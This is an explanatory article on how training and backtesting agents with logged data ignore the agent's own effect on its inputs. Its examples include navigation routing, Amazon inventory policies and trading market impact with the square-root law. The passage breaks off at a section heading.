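# How training on logged data hides an agent's own influence until deployment

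## What does it mean for an agent's own influence to be missing from its training data?

Many automated systems learn how to act from past records. A trading program learns from old prices, a recommender from old clicks, and a driving system from recorded traffic. Those records stay the same whatever the new system does. Once the system is running, its actions can affect prices, users or traffic, so results measured on the records may no longer hold.

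A navigation app might choose between two roads, with logs showing that road A takes 20 minutes and road B takes 30. Every 100 extra cars add 2 minutes to road A, while road B has room to spare. If the app sends 50 cars to road A, the trip takes 21 minutes and the advice was good. If it sends 1,000, the trip takes 40 minutes, so those drivers lose ten minutes instead of saving ten, and the drivers who were already going to use road A lose twenty. The break-even point is 500 cars. The travel times in the logs are all correct, but they don't include a morning when the app sent 1,000 cars to road A.

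Traffic researchers call this problem the "flash crowd effect", a term that *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (2024) uses for many drivers getting the same shortest path at the same time. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, looked for it by feeding routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom into traffic simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers who follow the routes from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten. In heavy Roman traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first, were lowest at 20 percent adoption for Bing Maps and 40 percent for Google Maps, and later rose above the level with no navigation service, by 9.1 and 2.2 percent respectively. In Milan, however, routes from Google Maps and TomTom still cut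 emissions by about a fifth at full adoption. So whether emissions rise or fall, and by how much, depends on the roads. The researchers requested routes for typical rather than live traffic, so the simulated jams could not alter the advice. A live service that steers drivers around jams would probably do somewhat better.

### The basic terms

A *log* is a record of past situations, the actions taken in them and what followed. A *policy* is a rule, often a trained model, that chooses an action from what it observes. The *logging policy* is the policy, human or machine, whose actions produced the log, and the *target policy* is the new policy that someone wants to train or evaluate using the log. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) uses a streaming service's home page as its running example. The logging policy chose the playlist or podcast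 that each visitor saw, and the target policy is a possible replacement that the company wants to evaluate before deploying it to any users.

An *exogenous input* is one that the policy's actions cannot change, such as the weather for a navigation app, while an *endogenous input* is one they can change, such as the traffic. *Replay* means training or testing a policy while recorded inputs play back unchanged. To make the *no-influence assumption* is to treat an endogenous input as exogenous. This is a decent approximation for the app with 50 cars, where it is off by one minute, but it gives the wrong answer about which road to take for the app with 1,000 cars.

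Replay is an excellent method when the inputs are exogenous. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose stock tomorrow equals today's stock plus the order minus demand, with a minimum of zero. If the shop has 10 units, orders 5 and faces demand for 8, it ends with 7. It can calculate, without an experiment, that it would have ended with 2 if it had ordered nothing. The same record of demand can be used to score any ordering rule, provided that the shop knows how stock and profit depend on orders and demand, and that orders don't affect demand. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) includes the second condition in its definition, which allows the next input to depend on earlier inputs but not on the agent's action. If regular customers stop coming after they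 find the shelf empty, demand becomes endogenous, and the same calculation gives a wrong answer without any warning.

### Four ways in which influence goes missing

Replay is the plainest case of missing influence, because recorded inputs cannot react to what the agent does. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) examined household robots that fetch and put away objects before anyone asks. Developers usually test such robots against a fixed record of a person's day, assuming that the robot will keep meeting the situations it saw in training and that the person's goals will not change. Patel and Chernova imagine a busy person who always makes a quick breakfast of eggs, toast and hash browns. If the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make an omelet, which is not in the record.

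They then tested two published methods with a simulated user, a language model that could accept, undo or redirect what the robot did. The methods' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both wrong and missed moves, fell from 0.634 and 0.677 on the fixed record to 0.216 and 0.002 with the simulated user. The drop somewhat exaggerates the damage, since an oracle that knew the user's future moves scored only 0.617 in the same test, but most of the gap remains. Changed goals like the omelet explain almost none of it, because the simulated user's goals stayed nearly fixed. The robots misplaced things, met situations unlike those in the record, and then made further mistakes.

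Training also misses an agent's influence when the effects come after the period it measures. A car that joins road A at 8:00 lengthens the queue for drivers who arrive at 8:20. If training scores each piece of advice only by the trip of the driver who received it, the delay to everyone else is left out. Work on recommenders often uses this short horizon by design. In the set-up that Douglas and colleagues describe as standard, the reward for a recommendation is immediate, nothing carries over to the next visit, and visitors come from a distribution that does not change. That may be reasonable for comparing two playlists in one slot on one page, but it doesn't penalize a recommender that slowly drives some of its users away.

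A log can also fail to show an effect because the logged actions were too small or too few. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves the extreme case, where the forecaster only watched. He writes the next outcome as

Y = μ(H) + βA + ε,

where H is the history so far, μ(H) the outcome to expect if nobody acts, A the action, β the strength of its effect and ε random noise. In records made by watching, A is always zero, so the term βA vanishes and every value of β fits the data equally well. Suppose that μ(H) is just H, and that a forecaster predicts H and then acts on the prediction with A = H. On the records its mean squared error equals σ², the variance of the noise. In use the error is β²E[H²] + σ², where E[H²] is the average of H squared, and the records give no hint of the first term. Another ten years of the same records would not help. For a trader, β would stand for market impact, the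 price change caused by the trader's own orders.

Small actions are nearly as uninformative as none. Suppose travel time on road A varies from morning to morning with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If fifty cars shift the average by 1 minute, an analyst would need about 390 mornings with those cars and 390 without them for an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift. A thousand cars shift it by 20 minutes, which anyone would notice within days. The effect per car measured at 50 cars also might not hold at 1,000, where the road may be close to full.

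Schmitt also derives a limit on how far off a replayed score can be, at least for predictions one step ahead. Apart from a constant that depends on how errors are scored, the gap is at most the sensitivity of the outcome to the action times the size of the action. For road A, that is 0.02 minutes per car times the number of cars. Replay can therefore be a safe test for an elaborate model that directs little traffic, but not for a crude one that directs a lot. Using this limit requires knowing the sensitivity, which cannot be learned from records made by watching.

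Finally, a training method can miss an effect that the log does contain. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that does a daily task either by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's reward for both gaits. The log shows this decline. A method that attributes all change to outside causes will track the decline but keep choosing to run, because running still earns more than walking on any given day. If each run reduced all later rewards by 5 percent (a figure chosen here for illustration), a robot that always ran would have earned about 86 after 11 days, and one that always walked would have earned 88. The running robot's total could never exceed 200, which the walking robot would reach on day 25.

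The robot's log can also mislead in a subtler way. If the robot mostly ran while the log was being made, the logged reward for walking declines too. That decline reflects what happens to the reward for walking when the robot mostly runs, but a careless analyst will conclude that walking itself leads to poor rewards in the future.

A log that records actions alongside their consequences does contain some of the agent's influence, sometimes a good deal of it. If the navigation app logged how many cars it sent to road A each morning, and the number varied for reasons unrelated to traffic, an ordinary regression would recover the delay of 2 minutes per 100 cars. Schmitt proves a similar result for randomized actions, with an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. But if the app had sent more cars on mornings when road A was quiet anyway, the regression would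 underestimate the delay and might even estimate that extra cars speed up the road. Chandak and colleagues estimate influence from logs without controlling the experiment, but they must assume that the way performance changes from one day to the next is stable, and that the logging policy was reasonably likely to take the actions in question.

### Problems that look similar

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the phenomenon *auto-induced distribution shift*, a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. They contrast it with the case of a crash predictor that learned from summer data and is then used on snowy roads, where the snow would have come without the predictor. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the data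 it is meant to predict. It gives a similar contrast from hospitals, where an aging population changes the mix of patients whatever the software does, whereas a triage model may itself change which patients arrive and when.

The two kinds of shift need different remedies. Data from last winter will help with snow, but no data from before the triage model was deployed can contain its effect. Both shifts may happen at once, and a fall in accuracy does not by itself show which one is responsible. Auto-induced shift is not always harmful. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, drivers avoid the crashes it predicts, which is its purpose.

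Overfitting is a separate failure, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training sample and so predicts poorly on new records from the same source. The navigation app's estimate is correct for a world in which the app gives no advice, and it would pass a test on held-out records because road A took 20 minutes on those mornings as well.

A policy may also choose actions that nobody has tried. This is the main worry in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions earn reward from a fixed dataset and cannot try any itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the field's "central danger", and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points to combinations of situation and action that the dataset barely covers. If the logs hold no trips on some road C, the app's estimate for it may be badly wrong even for a single car that delays nobody. Road A is the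 opposite case, because the logs hold thousands of trips on it but no morning with 1,000 extra cars. The distinction between the two problems depends on what counts as one action, since the logs thoroughly cover "send this driver to A" but nobody has tried "send 1,000 drivers to A".

Economists made this argument long before machine learning researchers did. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who held that economic forecasts fail because they affect what they forecast. The best-known version is Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which objected to judging new government policies by relations estimated under old ones. Those relations summarize decisions by people and firms, and the decisions depend on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the relations too. In Lucas's example, firms produce more when prices rise faster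 than they expected. While average inflation is steady, the data show a stable link between higher inflation and higher output, and a government might try to exploit it. Once inflation is permanently higher, firms expect it and the extra output disappears. Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods, but he held that policy comparisons made with them were "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period". He proposed estimating how behavior varies with the policy rule itself, which requires rules that people know and understand. The general problem can arise without expectations, though, since 1,000 extra cars slow road A down whether or not anyone expected them.

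## How does training on logs build in the assumption that the agent changes nothing?

The no-influence assumption usually enters before training starts, when someone lists the variables that matter, decides which of them the agent can change, and uses recordings for the rest. Training cannot reveal how the agent affects a recorded variable, because the recording stays the same whatever the agent does.

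### A decision process with exogenous inputs

The standard formal version is a *decision process with exogenous inputs*. It divides the situation at time t into a part x, which the agent's actions change, and a stream of outside inputs ξ, which they don't. Slightly simplified, the definition in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* links the two by a pair of rules:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, ξₜ) and rₜ = r(xₜ, aₜ, ξₜ),

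where a is the action and r the reward. The designer knows both rules. Only the probability distribution of ξ is unknown, and it is the same whatever the agent does. For a shop, x is the stock, a the order, ξ the demand, and f the arithmetic that gives tomorrow's stock. The paper describes the independence of the inputs as a first-order approximation, which seems fair for many of its applications.

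A recorded run of inputs is called a *trace*. As with the shop's record of demand, a single trace can score any policy. Because the policy doesn't affect which traces occur, the average over many recorded traces is also an unbiased estimate of what the policy would earn in use. There is no need for importance weighting, which counts each logged outcome by how much likelier its action is under the target policy than under the logging policy. For the shop, the replay loop goes like this:

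1. Pick a trace from the log and set the starting stock.
2. Give the policy the current stock and the demand so far, and let it choose an order.
3. Look up the next recorded demand.
4. Use the rules to work out the profit and the remaining stock.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the trace ends, and add up the profit.
6. Adjust the policy to raise its average total over many traces, and start again.

Step 3 builds in the assumption because the program looks up demand regardless of the orders. Suppose the shop buys units for $6 and sells them for $10, orders arrive at once, and stock left after three days is worthless. The log shows demand of 4, 9 and 2 units on three days when the shop never ran out. A policy that tops the shelf up to 5 units every morning buys 14 units, sells 11 and earns $26. Topping up to 9 units means buying 22, selling 15 and earning $18, so the 5-unit policy looks better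 in replay. But under that policy the shop turns away four customers on the second day. If it therefore loses one of its two sales on the third day, the 5-unit policy earns only $16, less than the 9-unit policy's $18.

Step 6 often uses calculus. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) train Amazon's ordering policy by differentiating total profit with respect to the policy's parameters, a method they call DirectBackprop. An order affects later profit through the stock it leaves behind, and the chain rule accounts for this effect from week to week. An order may also affect later demand, but training treats recorded demand as a constant, so its derivative is zero. Each training step therefore improves the policy for a world in which orders don't affect demand.

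### Planning with the whole trace in hand

A program that replays a trace also has access to the later data in it, which *hindsight learning* uses. Given demand of 4, 9 and 2, an optimizer can calculate that the best orders were 4, 9 and 2, for a profit of $60. No real shop could have known that when placing its orders, but the answer is useful for training.

The method draws a trace, runs the current policy on it and collects the states the policy reaches. In each state, the optimizer scores every available action by the total reward it would lead to if all later actions were the best possible for that trace. A neural network then learns from these scores. In deployment, the network acts without the optimizer, because the future trace that the optimizer needs isn't available.

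The method averages the scores instead of copying the best action from each trace, which matters because the action that is most often best can have a worse average. In the paper's example, a sailor must choose a route before knowing the wind. With an east wind, which has a probability of 49 percent, route 1 takes 100 units of time and route 2 takes 1. With a west wind, route 1 takes 50 and route 2 takes 51. Route 1 is faster 51 percent of the time, but it takes 74.5 units on average, while route 2 takes 26.5.

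The scores are too optimistic because they assume that later actions will use information that no real agent has. This does no harm if it inflates all actions' scores equally, but otherwise it can change which action looks best, an error that the paper calls *hindsight bias*. For some packing problems with independent arrivals, the total loss from this bias stays below a constant however long the problem runs, but the paper also proves that in other problems the loss grows in proportion to the running time.

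The main test was assigning virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) to physical servers in a cloud. With 80 servers and replayed requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the two versions of hindsight learning kept 4.33 and 3.71 fewer servers busy on average than a standard packing rule. No method could have saved more than 4.96 servers. Three ordinary reinforcement learning methods did slightly worse than the packing rule. On newer records from five clusters of servers, hindsight learning saved between 0.02 and 3.20 servers, and the saving was statistically significant in three of the clusters.

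Both training and testing replayed recorded requests, so neither could show a customer resending a rejected request or moving to another provider. This omission is probably small here, because customers have little reason to care which server runs their virtual machine.

The assumption that the agent changes nothing can matter much more in other settings, because a hindsight planner chooses the actions that best exploit the recorded inputs. Liang and colleagues test a related method on a storage operator that buys and sells at recorded prices. Given the same problem, a hindsight planner would fill the store when the price was lowest and empty it when the price was highest. This plan works for a home battery, which is too small to affect the price. A store large enough to power a city would raise the low price as it bought and lower the high price as it sold, and the planner's scores would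 include neither effect.

### Why replay is so attractive

If the inputs really are exogenous, the agent never has to experiment. Liang and colleagues prove that an agent that always takes the action that currently looks best can keep its total loss over K runs growing no faster than the square root of K, so its average loss per run shrinks toward zero. In the basic version of the result, the bound doesn't depend on the number of stock levels or order sizes.

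They also prove that this fails if f or r is unknown. For every algorithm that never experiments, there is then some problem on which its loss grows in proportion to K. This result applies when demand reacts to stock by an unknown rule, because demand is then part of the state that the agent changes. To learn the rule, the shop would have to try different stock levels and see what customers do.

Experiments can be expensive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how Meta collected data to train a program that bids for advertising space. For two weeks, Meta added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percent to the bids on a fraction of the traffic, which lowered performance by about half a percent. Meta does not run half-trained bidding policies on live traffic, because even a slightly bad one can lose millions of dollars within hours.

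Alibaba trained a bidding program on replayed auction logs, simulating 200 billion auctions in about two hours. In live tests, the program raised purchases per unit of advertising cost by 35 percent for ten advertisers whose keywords didn't overlap, but by only 6 percent for a thousand advertisers who competed with each other. Rawat attributes the difference to competition, since each advertiser's new bids change the auctions that the others face. The two groups contained different advertisers, so there may be other causes. But training the thousand bidders together, with a shared reward, raised their gain to 13 percent, which suggests that competition explains a large part of the difference.

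### How accurate is replay when the assumption holds?

Madeka and colleagues prove a bound on the error of replay. Let J be a policy's true average reward per product over T periods, and Ĵ its average in replay on n products. Rewards in a single period lie between Rmin and Rmax. For a finite set of M candidate policies, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the set satisfies

|J − Ĵ| ≤ T(Rmax − Rmin) √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n ).

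With a million policies, 80,000 products and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), 2M/δ is 40 million, and its natural logarithm is 17.5. Dividing by 160,000, twice the number of products, and taking the square root gives 0.0105, so the error is about 1 percent of the largest possible range of total reward. Raising the number of policies to a trillion increases the error only to 1.4 percent. In reinforcement learning generally, testing many policies can require far more data.

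It is less reassuring in practice because a few products sell far more than the rest, so 1 percent of the largest possible range may be a lot of money. If weekly rewards can span $100,000 but the average product earns $500 a week, 1 percent of the range is $1,000, twice the average.

The set of policies is also much larger than a million when the policy is a neural network. A small network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 320,000 possible settings, so the bound exceeds the whole range. But when eight finished policies are tested on 80,000 fresh traces, the bound is 0.6 percent.

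The bound also assumes that products are independent, but holidays and recessions affect many of them at once. If every pair of products had a correlation of 0.01, the average over 80,000 products would be about as noisy as an average over 100 independent ones.

All of these problems make the estimate noisier than it looks, but unlike the agent's influence, they don't push it in a particular direction. The short proof of the bound shows why influence does. For any one policy, the replayed reward on each product has the correct expected value because the recorded trace comes from the same distribution the policy would meet in use. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value, then bounds the error for that policy. Adding up the probabilities that this bound fails for each policy extends the result to all M policies.

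If actions move the trace, the claim about the expected value is false. The log contains traces from the distribution that the logging policy produced, while the target policy would produce a different one. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, and Ĵ still settles down as the number of products grows, but it settles on the wrong number. The bound becomes

|J − Ĵ| ≤ T(Rmax − Rmin) ( d + √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n ) ),

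where d is the average distance between the two distributions, measured by the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. More products do nothing to reduce d. In the shop example, a million similar traces would make the estimate of $26 more precise without moving it any closer to $16.

### Amazon's inventory system

Madeka and colleagues treat demand, selling price, purchase cost, and lead time (the wait between an order and its delivery) as exogenous. They assume that "nothing in this set is influenced by our actions".

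The assumption is easier to justify for some variables than for others. Amazon often matches competitors' prices, so its prices move for reasons unrelated to its stock. This would no longer hold if it cut prices to clear products it had overbought. Purchase costs can depend on the size of the order, as the paper acknowledges, and a supplier may take longer to fill a very large order. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) adds two conditions. Price is exogenous only if the agent doesn't set it, and demand is exogenous only if the record is "uncensored", meaning that it includes unmet demand.

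Sales records don't include unmet demand. If 50 people want a product and the warehouse has 30, the record shows 30 sales, so the old ordering policy has already influenced the data. Madeka and colleagues correct for this with page views. They multiply the views a product received while out of stock by its usual rate of purchases per view, and add the result to actual sales. Suppose a product had 1,000 views in a week, 600 of them while it was in stock, and sold 30 units. The purchase rate is 5 percent. At that rate, the other 400 views would have brought 20 more sales, so the corrected demand is 50.

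This correction is sensible, but it assumes that people who found the product unavailable would have bought it at the usual rate. It also takes the number of views as given. If the website shows unavailable products less prominently, fewer people will view them and the estimate will be too low. More importantly, the correction removes an effect of the old policy from the record without adding any effect that the new policy would have. Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which only 15 to 23 percent of customers were willing to delay a purchase when an item was out of stock. The simulator counts the others as lost sales for that week, and next week's demand is the same as if they had found what they wanted.

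The backtest used weekly data on 80,000 products from April 2017 to August 2019, with the first 104 weeks for training and the last 19 for testing. The table gives each policy's total reward as a percentage of what perfect foresight would have earned, for three starting stock levels. The newsvendor rule orders up to a level that balances the cost of too much stock against the cost of too little, and the scaled version adjusts that order for delivery times. A3C, SAC and ARS are general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms.

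| Policy | No starting stock | Actual past stock | Stock left by newsvendor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DirectBackprop | 58.4 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| ARS | 55.9 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Scaled newsvendor rule | 47.4 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| A3C | 41.6 | 67.8 | 71.2 |
| SAC | 41.1 | 67.1 | 70.5 |
| Newsvendor rule | 29.3 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| One period at a time | 13.6 | 52.1 | 56.5 |

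In the last column, DirectBackprop beats the newsvendor rule by 21 percent (the paper's text gives 23 percent, which doesn't match its own figures). It beats the scaled rule by only 7 percent, and with the actual past stock it comes second to ARS. The simulator also left out known features of the business. It drew lead times from a forecast instead of using the recorded ones, assumed that suppliers always delivered in full, and didn't limit order sizes. Madeka and colleagues warn that such gaps could make the relative improvements meaningless. For example, if suppliers often deliver only part of an order, a policy that always buys too much might do best in reality because of its extra stock.

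A 26-week live trial then randomly assigned each of 10,000 products to DirectBackprop or to the newsvendor rule, the production system at the time. DirectBackprop held 12 ± 6 percent less inventory, with no statistically significant difference in revenue.

This is good evidence that the method works. A policy that had learned entirely from replay ran part of a real business for half a year with less stock. The backtest had also shown DirectBackprop ordering less than the other policies, so the trial confirms the direction of that prediction. But it doesn't test the predicted 21 percent gain in reward (revenue minus purchasing costs), because the paper reports only stock and revenue for the trial. The paper also gives no margin of error for revenue, so a small loss of sales could have gone unnoticed. And if customers gradually learned to shop elsewhere, the effect might take longer than 26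 weeks to show up in the data.

Alibaba has since gone further with a system called DeepStock, which according to Rawat was managing orders for more than 100,000 products by October 2025. In a pilot on a hand-picked tenth of its international products, stock sat in warehouses for 9.5 fewer days and products were out of stock slightly less often. After the full rollout, the improvement was one day for international products and two for domestic ones, with no change in stock-outs. The hand-picked products may have had more room for improvement. The methods also differed, since the pilot compared real groups of products and the rollout compared the new system with a simulation of the old one. If that simulation used recorded demand, it applied the no-influence assumption to the old policy, because the demand was recorded under the new policy and leaves out any effect the old one would have had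 on customers.

### What later Amazon work puts back

The 2022 system tracked one national total for each product. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) studies what changes when the policy also decides where to keep the stock. Suppose Amazon has 10 units of a product in New York and none in Los Angeles, and four people in Los Angeles order one. All four units have to cross the country. With 5 units in each city, the four orders could ship locally at low cost. If Amazon had always kept the stock in New York, its records would contain no example of the cheaper arrangement.

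Stock location also affects demand, because nearby stock can be delivered faster, and customers are more likely to buy when they are promised fast delivery. Savorgnan and colleagues therefore replay page views instead of purchases, and use a model to predict what each visitor would do under the new delivery promise. In their worked example, 30 percent of views lead to a purchase with two-day delivery, and 40 percent with one-day delivery. The replay keeps as many recorded choices as possible, so everyone who bought with two-day delivery still buys with one-day delivery, and each of the others buys with a probability of one in seven, which brings the total to 40 percent.

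Purchases can now change with the policy, but page views still can't. If fast delivery makes people visit the site more often, or slow delivery drives them away, the replay won't show it.

Shipping costs link products, because sending two items in one box is much cheaper than sending them separately. A proper backtest must therefore simulate all products together, in chronological order. The 2022 bound also does not cover this system, because it assumes that each product's reward depends only on its own history.

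Running Amazon's real shipping software for billions of simulated orders would be too slow, so Savorgnan and colleagues trained a fast model to imitate it. They tested the model on data from the first half of 2024. When they compared its regional forecasts with actual shipments, the slope was 0.96, where 1 is ideal, versus 0.28 for a rule that always ships from the nearest warehouse with stock. But these shipments all came from Amazon's existing way of placing inventory. The paper describes a test in which the real software would process stock positions created by new policies but reports no results, so the model's accuracy in the situations that matter most for training a new policy is still unknown.

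Plain replay remains in use too. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (Maggiar, 2026) starts from an ordering policy trained on stored historical traces and adds a model of what it costs to depart from that policy's orders. Amazon could use such a model to decide whether a supplier's one-time discount justifies a larger purchase. The cost estimates come from the same kind of replay, so they leave out any effect of the unusual order on demand or lead times, and such effects are most likely when an order is much larger or smaller than normal.

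### Other ways to build in the assumption

Replay at least simulates the agent's effect on its own stock, which ordinary supervised learning usually doesn't do. Supervised learning treats each logged example as an independent draw from a fixed distribution, learns to predict the outcome, and leaves the decision to a separate rule. The fixed distribution implies that the agent changes none of the variables, so nobody has to list which ones it can change. Rawat argues that this approach is sufficient as long as actions don't feed back into the process that generates the data. When they do, forecasts and decisions determine each other.

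Suppose a shop forecasts next week's sales from last week's and orders that amount. It stocks 30 units, 50 people want one, and it sells 30. It then forecasts 30 for the next week, orders 30, and sells 30, so the forecast is exactly right. This can continue for years while the shop loses 20 sales a week. Models that learn to continue recorded sequences can also treat their own actions as evidence about the situation, which is a mistake.

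An objective that scores only the next step, like the recommenders' immediate rewards, can do even more harm. Rawat simulates a fishery in which the fish grow back by at most 1 unit per period and a boat can catch at most 1.5. An agent that maximizes the current period's profit always catches 1.5 and earns about 2.8 per period, compared with 1.9 for the largest sustainable catch, but within about 15 periods the fish are nearly gone. Over 500 periods, this agent earns 753 units less profit than the best policy, while a rule that always catches half a unit, without learning, earns 447 less. In a ten-period test, though, the agent that destroys the fishery would have earned more.

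Amazon's backtest has a milder version of the same problem, where the policy that planned one period at a time scored lowest in every column. Planning further ahead helps in both cases because the simulation includes the effect of today's action on the remaining fish or stock. In the fishery, an agent that estimated the growth rate from its own catches and planned ahead fell only 14 units short. Planning ahead doesn't help with the agent's effects on the recorded inputs. However many weeks Amazon's simulator covers, the same customers will keep visiting the same pages, even if the products were out of stock every time.

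## How much does a trading backtest miss?

The no-influence error is easiest to measure in trading, because exchanges record every order and the error can be measured in money. A *backtest* scores a trading policy on historical data, usually by replaying old prices. Those prices include the effects of everyone who traded at the time, but not the market impact of the policy's own orders. This omission hardly matters for a small investor, but it can turn a large fund's predicted profit into a loss.

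### What happens when an order arrives

Most exchanges run a *limit order book*, a list of the prices and quantities at which people are willing to trade. A limit order joins the list and waits for someone to accept it. A market order trades at once at the best available prices. Suppose the highest bid for a stock is $99.99, and sellers offer 200 shares at $100.01, 500 at $100.02 and 600 at $100.03. The mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best offer, is $100. A market order to buy 1,000 shares takes everything at the two lowest prices and 300 at $100.03, for an average of $100.021. The lowest offer is now $100.03, so the next buyer pays more.

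After a buy order uses up waiting offers, some sellers may refill the gap, while others may notice the buying and raise their prices. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) call the effect of using up the offers direct impact and the effect of other people's adjustments indirect impact. A recorded order book is enough to model direct impact, but not indirect impact.

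### How backtests charge for trading

The simplest backtests let a policy trade any quantity at the last recorded price, so a buyer might pay $100 a share for a thousand shares or a million. Somewhat better backtests charge buyers the lowest offer, here $100.01. That price is still too low for an order of 1,000 shares when fewer are on offer. *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (Vyetrenko and Xu, 2019) avoids this by filling only the quantity on offer at that price.

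Replaying the whole order book is more realistic. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (Jerome, Palmer and Savani, 2022) inserts an agent's orders into the recorded order flow of 13 US stocks, with 50 price levels on each side, so a large market buy order fills at increasingly higher prices. The replay is exact if the agent does nothing, but the recorded orders don't react to its trades. Even after the agent buys heavily, a seller who would have raised the price sells at the old one. Jerome and colleagues accept this assumption for small orders but warn that it fails when the agent makes up too much of the flow. Vyetrenko and Xu imitate the missing reaction by jumping ahead in the record to the next similar trade or unfavorable price move.

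Many backtests use a flat fee instead, commonly 10 basis points (0.1%). For the 1,000 shares, this comes to 10 cents a share, about five times the actual cost of 2.1 cents a share above the mid-price. The fee would still be 10 cents a share for an order of a million shares. A policy trained with a flat fee can learn to skip trades with small expected gains, but the fee creates no incentive to keep orders small.

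*Impact models* make the cost per share rise with the size of the order. The best known goes back to Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss, who separated two effects. *Temporary impact* is the extra cost of wanting shares right now, and it disappears once the order is complete. *Permanent impact* is a lasting change in the price, which happens because other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, use a version with three terms. For a purchase of x shares at price P, they are:

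- permanent impact: ½ασ(x/V) · xP
- spread: ε · xP
- temporary impact: βσ(x/V) · xP

Here V is the average number of shares traded per day, σ is the daily volatility (the standard deviation of daily returns), and ε is half the gap between bid and offer as a fraction of the price. α and β are constants that must be estimated. The price shifts by ασ(x/V)P in total, but the buyer pays only half of this on average because the shift builds up while the order fills. With α and β equal to 1, volatility of 2 percent and ε of 5 basis points, an order for 1 percent of daily volume costs 8 basis points and an order for 10 percent costs 35.

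Permanent impact also affects later trades. A fund that buys the same stock every day pays prices that its own earlier purchases have raised. The shares it already holds appear to gain value, but this profit may vanish when it sells them. In Abbade and Costa's simulation, even the "permanent" shift fades, with a half-life of five days.

### The square-root law

In these formulas the price moves in proportion to the size of the order. Real markets behave differently when someone trades a large amount, usually by splitting it into many small orders over hours or days. On average, the price change between the start and the end of the whole order is close to

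I = Yσ√(Q/V),

where Q is the total size and Y is a constant not far from 1. An order four times as large therefore moves the price only twice as far.

The most thorough test of the exponent is *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which used records that distinguished individual traders in every liquid stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Sato and Kanazawa assumed that impact grows as Q to some power and estimated that power separately for each stock in each of two periods. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated data with a power of exactly one half gave the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so nearly all of the variation between stocks could be chance.

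Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found a power of 0.50 for Apple shares, with a much wider 95 percent interval of 0.32 to 0.66. The value of Y is less certain. Sato and Kanazawa's average across stocks was 0.84, while *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) gives about 0.5 for stocks in Paris. Vasaikar's estimate was 0.69, but the Apple data didn't identify traders, so Vasaikar had to treat runs of mostly buying or mostly selling as single orders. These runs include other people's trades, and correcting for them lowers Y to 0.34.

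These studies use orders that people chose to place. People tend to buy when they expect a rise, so some of the measured rise might have happened anyway. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) mentions the experiment that best answers this objection. In 2010 and 2011, the investment firm Capital Fund Management (CFM) made random trades, and the short-term impact of those trades was indistinguishable from that of its ordinary trades.

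Very small orders probably move the price in proportion to their size rather than to its square root, though the data on them are noisy. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) puts the range in which researchers typically observe the square-root law at up to about 10 percent of daily volume. Within the usual range, the speed of trading seems to make little difference. An order that makes up 1 percent of trading moves the price about as far as an order of the same size that makes up 0.1 percent and takes ten times as long.

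Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, notes that prices move roughly like a random walk and argues that they would do so with or without any one trader. Each trader's contribution must then also build up like a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud and colleagues at CFM reply that a typical distance is not an average movement in one direction. A large purchase raises the price on average, whereas the average movement of a random walk without drift is zero. For Bonart's argument to work, they say, market participants would have to recognize which anonymous trades belong together, which seems implausible.

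The dispute matters for backtests because the cause of the law determines when it will fail. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) removed one mechanism at a time in counterfactual tests. The law broke down substantially only when order splitting or the replenishment of offers was removed. If this is right, a backtest that uses the law also relies on other traders to keep refilling the order book.

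### How an order's size changes the result

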